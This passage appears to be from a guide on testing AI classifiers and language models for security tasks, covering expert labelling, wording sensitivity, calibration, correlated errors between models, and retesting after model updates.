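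Expert labels suit questions of judgement, such as how serious a flaw is. At least two experts should label each case separately, without seeing the tool's answer. Shahriar and colleagues did this on a small scale. Two of them sorted 14 types of flaw by whether detecting them takes reasoning or only recognising a pattern. They agreed on 13 and discussed the other one. If two experts disagree on 15 per cent of cases, a tool that disagrees with one of them on 15 per cent may be no worse than the other expert.

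Confirmed incidents are the best reference for recall, because investigators have established that an attack took place. They leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so a tool's recall on confirmed incidents is probably higher than its recall on all attacks. They also provide no harmless cases. Dismissed alerts can supply these, but a dismissal doesn't prove that the activity was harmless, so an analyst should investigate a sample of them before the team labels them harmless. The model's training data may include descriptions of public incidents and vulnerabilities, so recent or private ones make a fairer test.

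### Names, ratings and probabilities

Hiding the names of competing plans takes little effort and removes labels such as "optimal", which raised the grades of a poor plan in the study of controls. The tester should also shuffle the order of the plans. But a name such as "multi-factor authentication" describes what a control does, so replacing it with "control_4" is safe only if the prompt describes the control's effect.

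Fixed rating labels make scores easier to compare as long as each label has a written definition, but the ratings can still be wrong. One way to check them is with a severity ladder, a series of cases that differ mainly in how serious they are. Sharma and colleagues used four ladders of five customer complaints each. One starts with a typo in a settings menu and ends with a team locked out two hours before payroll runs. Jev's average rating never fell as the complaints became more serious, whether the scale had three, five or ten levels. Related answers should also agree. In another test, Jev correctly flagged requests that broke a policy, but then rated a third of them at the lowest severity, which the rules reserved for requests that complied.

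Their benchmark, TypedBench, covers models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They mainly recommend reporting accuracy as a median and a range across wordings. The table shows two of the benchmark's tasks, with 500 cases each. To set a ticket's priority, the model had to add up points for urgency, an angry customer and a paid account tier. Kev-9B is an open model of the same kind as Jev, while Gemma and Qwen are general language models that the researchers restricted to the listed answers.

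| Model | Phishing detection, median (range) | Ticket priority, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 98.4% (98.4–99.8%) | 87.4% (70.8–94.6%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.9% (96.0–99.8%) | 67.0% (64.0–71.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% (92.4–100%) | 52.1% (33.2–58.4%) |
| Kev-9B | 73.9% (68.4–75.6%) | 56.5% (47.6–66.0%) |

The ranges exclude wordings that the researchers wrote to mislead. Even so, Jev's accuracy on ticket priority varied by 24 points across restatements of the same rule, so a test with one wording could have made it look excellent or mediocre. Its range on phishing was narrow, but that range didn't include the reasonable question "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?", which lowered its accuracy by 23 points.

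TypedBench also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the probabilities change between wordings. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Like the L₁ distance, it can detect a change even when the top answer stays the same.

Sharma and colleagues correct their measure of calibration for chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model shows some gap between confidence and accuracy on a limited number of cases. They estimate the size of this chance gap, the noise floor, by drawing random outcomes that match the model's own confidence figures. With 500 cases, the floor ranged from 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points depending on the question, so a 4-point gap could be chance on one question and a serious fault on another. Jev's gap on phishing was 4.3 times the floor.

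If missing a phishing email is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, a tool should flag any email with more than a 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, chance of being phishing. Jev's top answer was almost always right, but Jev was underconfident and gave nearly every legitimate email a phishing probability above 4.8 per cent. Applying the cut-off flagged 498 of the 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate. A team that plans to act on a tool's probabilities should count the resulting actions before deploying it.

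These measures are more useful to a security team than the scores. The emails and tickets come from templates, and a small classifier reached 100 per cent on both tasks after training on similar messages, so real messages are probably harder. Many chat models do not provide probabilities. A rough substitute is the share of repeated runs that give each answer, though this measures consistency and may be a poor guide to accuracy.

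### When models agree

Teams often ask several models and take the majority answer. As with a second human reviewer, this helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose two models each misjudge 10 per cent of alerts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of alerts and both are right on 81 per cent, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1 time in 80. If their errors overlap more, so that both are wrong on 5 per cent of alerts, both are right on 85 per cent, and they are wrong 1 time in 18 when they agree.

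The evidence that models share errors comes mostly from outside security, but it is consistent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of models from seven families that did not meaningfully outperform its best member at judging how sentences relate.

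Stronger models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying design.

 

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This suits multiple-choice questions but is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, where two wrong answers are always the same. A security team should instead measure how often both models are wrong and compare this with the product of their error rates. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports such a comparison for three frontier models from different providers, each 91 to 93 per cent accurate at judging which of two answers people prefer. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

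Different kinds of models may also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares Jev with language models as graders and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

Agreement between models is especially weak evidence that they are right when they all read the same summary, search results or earlier verdict. The team can test for this by planting a false statement in cases with known answers and counting how many models follow it. If the tool checks such claims in a separate call, the team should run the test with that step switched on. Even when the models make some of the same errors, their disagreements can help identify cases for an analyst to review.

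### Retesting after a change

A new model version needs the full protocol, even if the provider reports better scores, because a more accurate model may respond differently to the team's wording. So does any change to the instructions, search tools, input limit or answer format, including an added instruction that sounds like a safeguard. When Hwang and colleagues told models to evaluate the options objectively, Llama's overall flip rate rose from 28.6 to 50.7 per cent, about the rate random answers would produce with two options.

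Providers can also change a hosted model without changing its name. To detect this, Sharma and colleagues ran a fixed set of 200 cases at the start of each session and compared the answers with those from the last accepted run. If the answers had drifted, they would not combine results from before and after the drift. Their evaluation of Jev took about 150,000 requests and cost roughly $5, so a daily check is affordable for a model this cheap.

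A set of 200 cases can detect only fairly large changes. Suppose an update corrects 5 wrong verdicts but makes 15 correct ones wrong, which lowers accuracy by 5 points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the update corrects 5 and makes 10 wrong, the p-value is 0.30, and the team could easily overlook a real decline. It helps to keep the results of successive checks and to rerun the full test on a schedule. The team should also add new cases when attackers change their methods or the network changes, because a fixed set can't show how the tool handles either.
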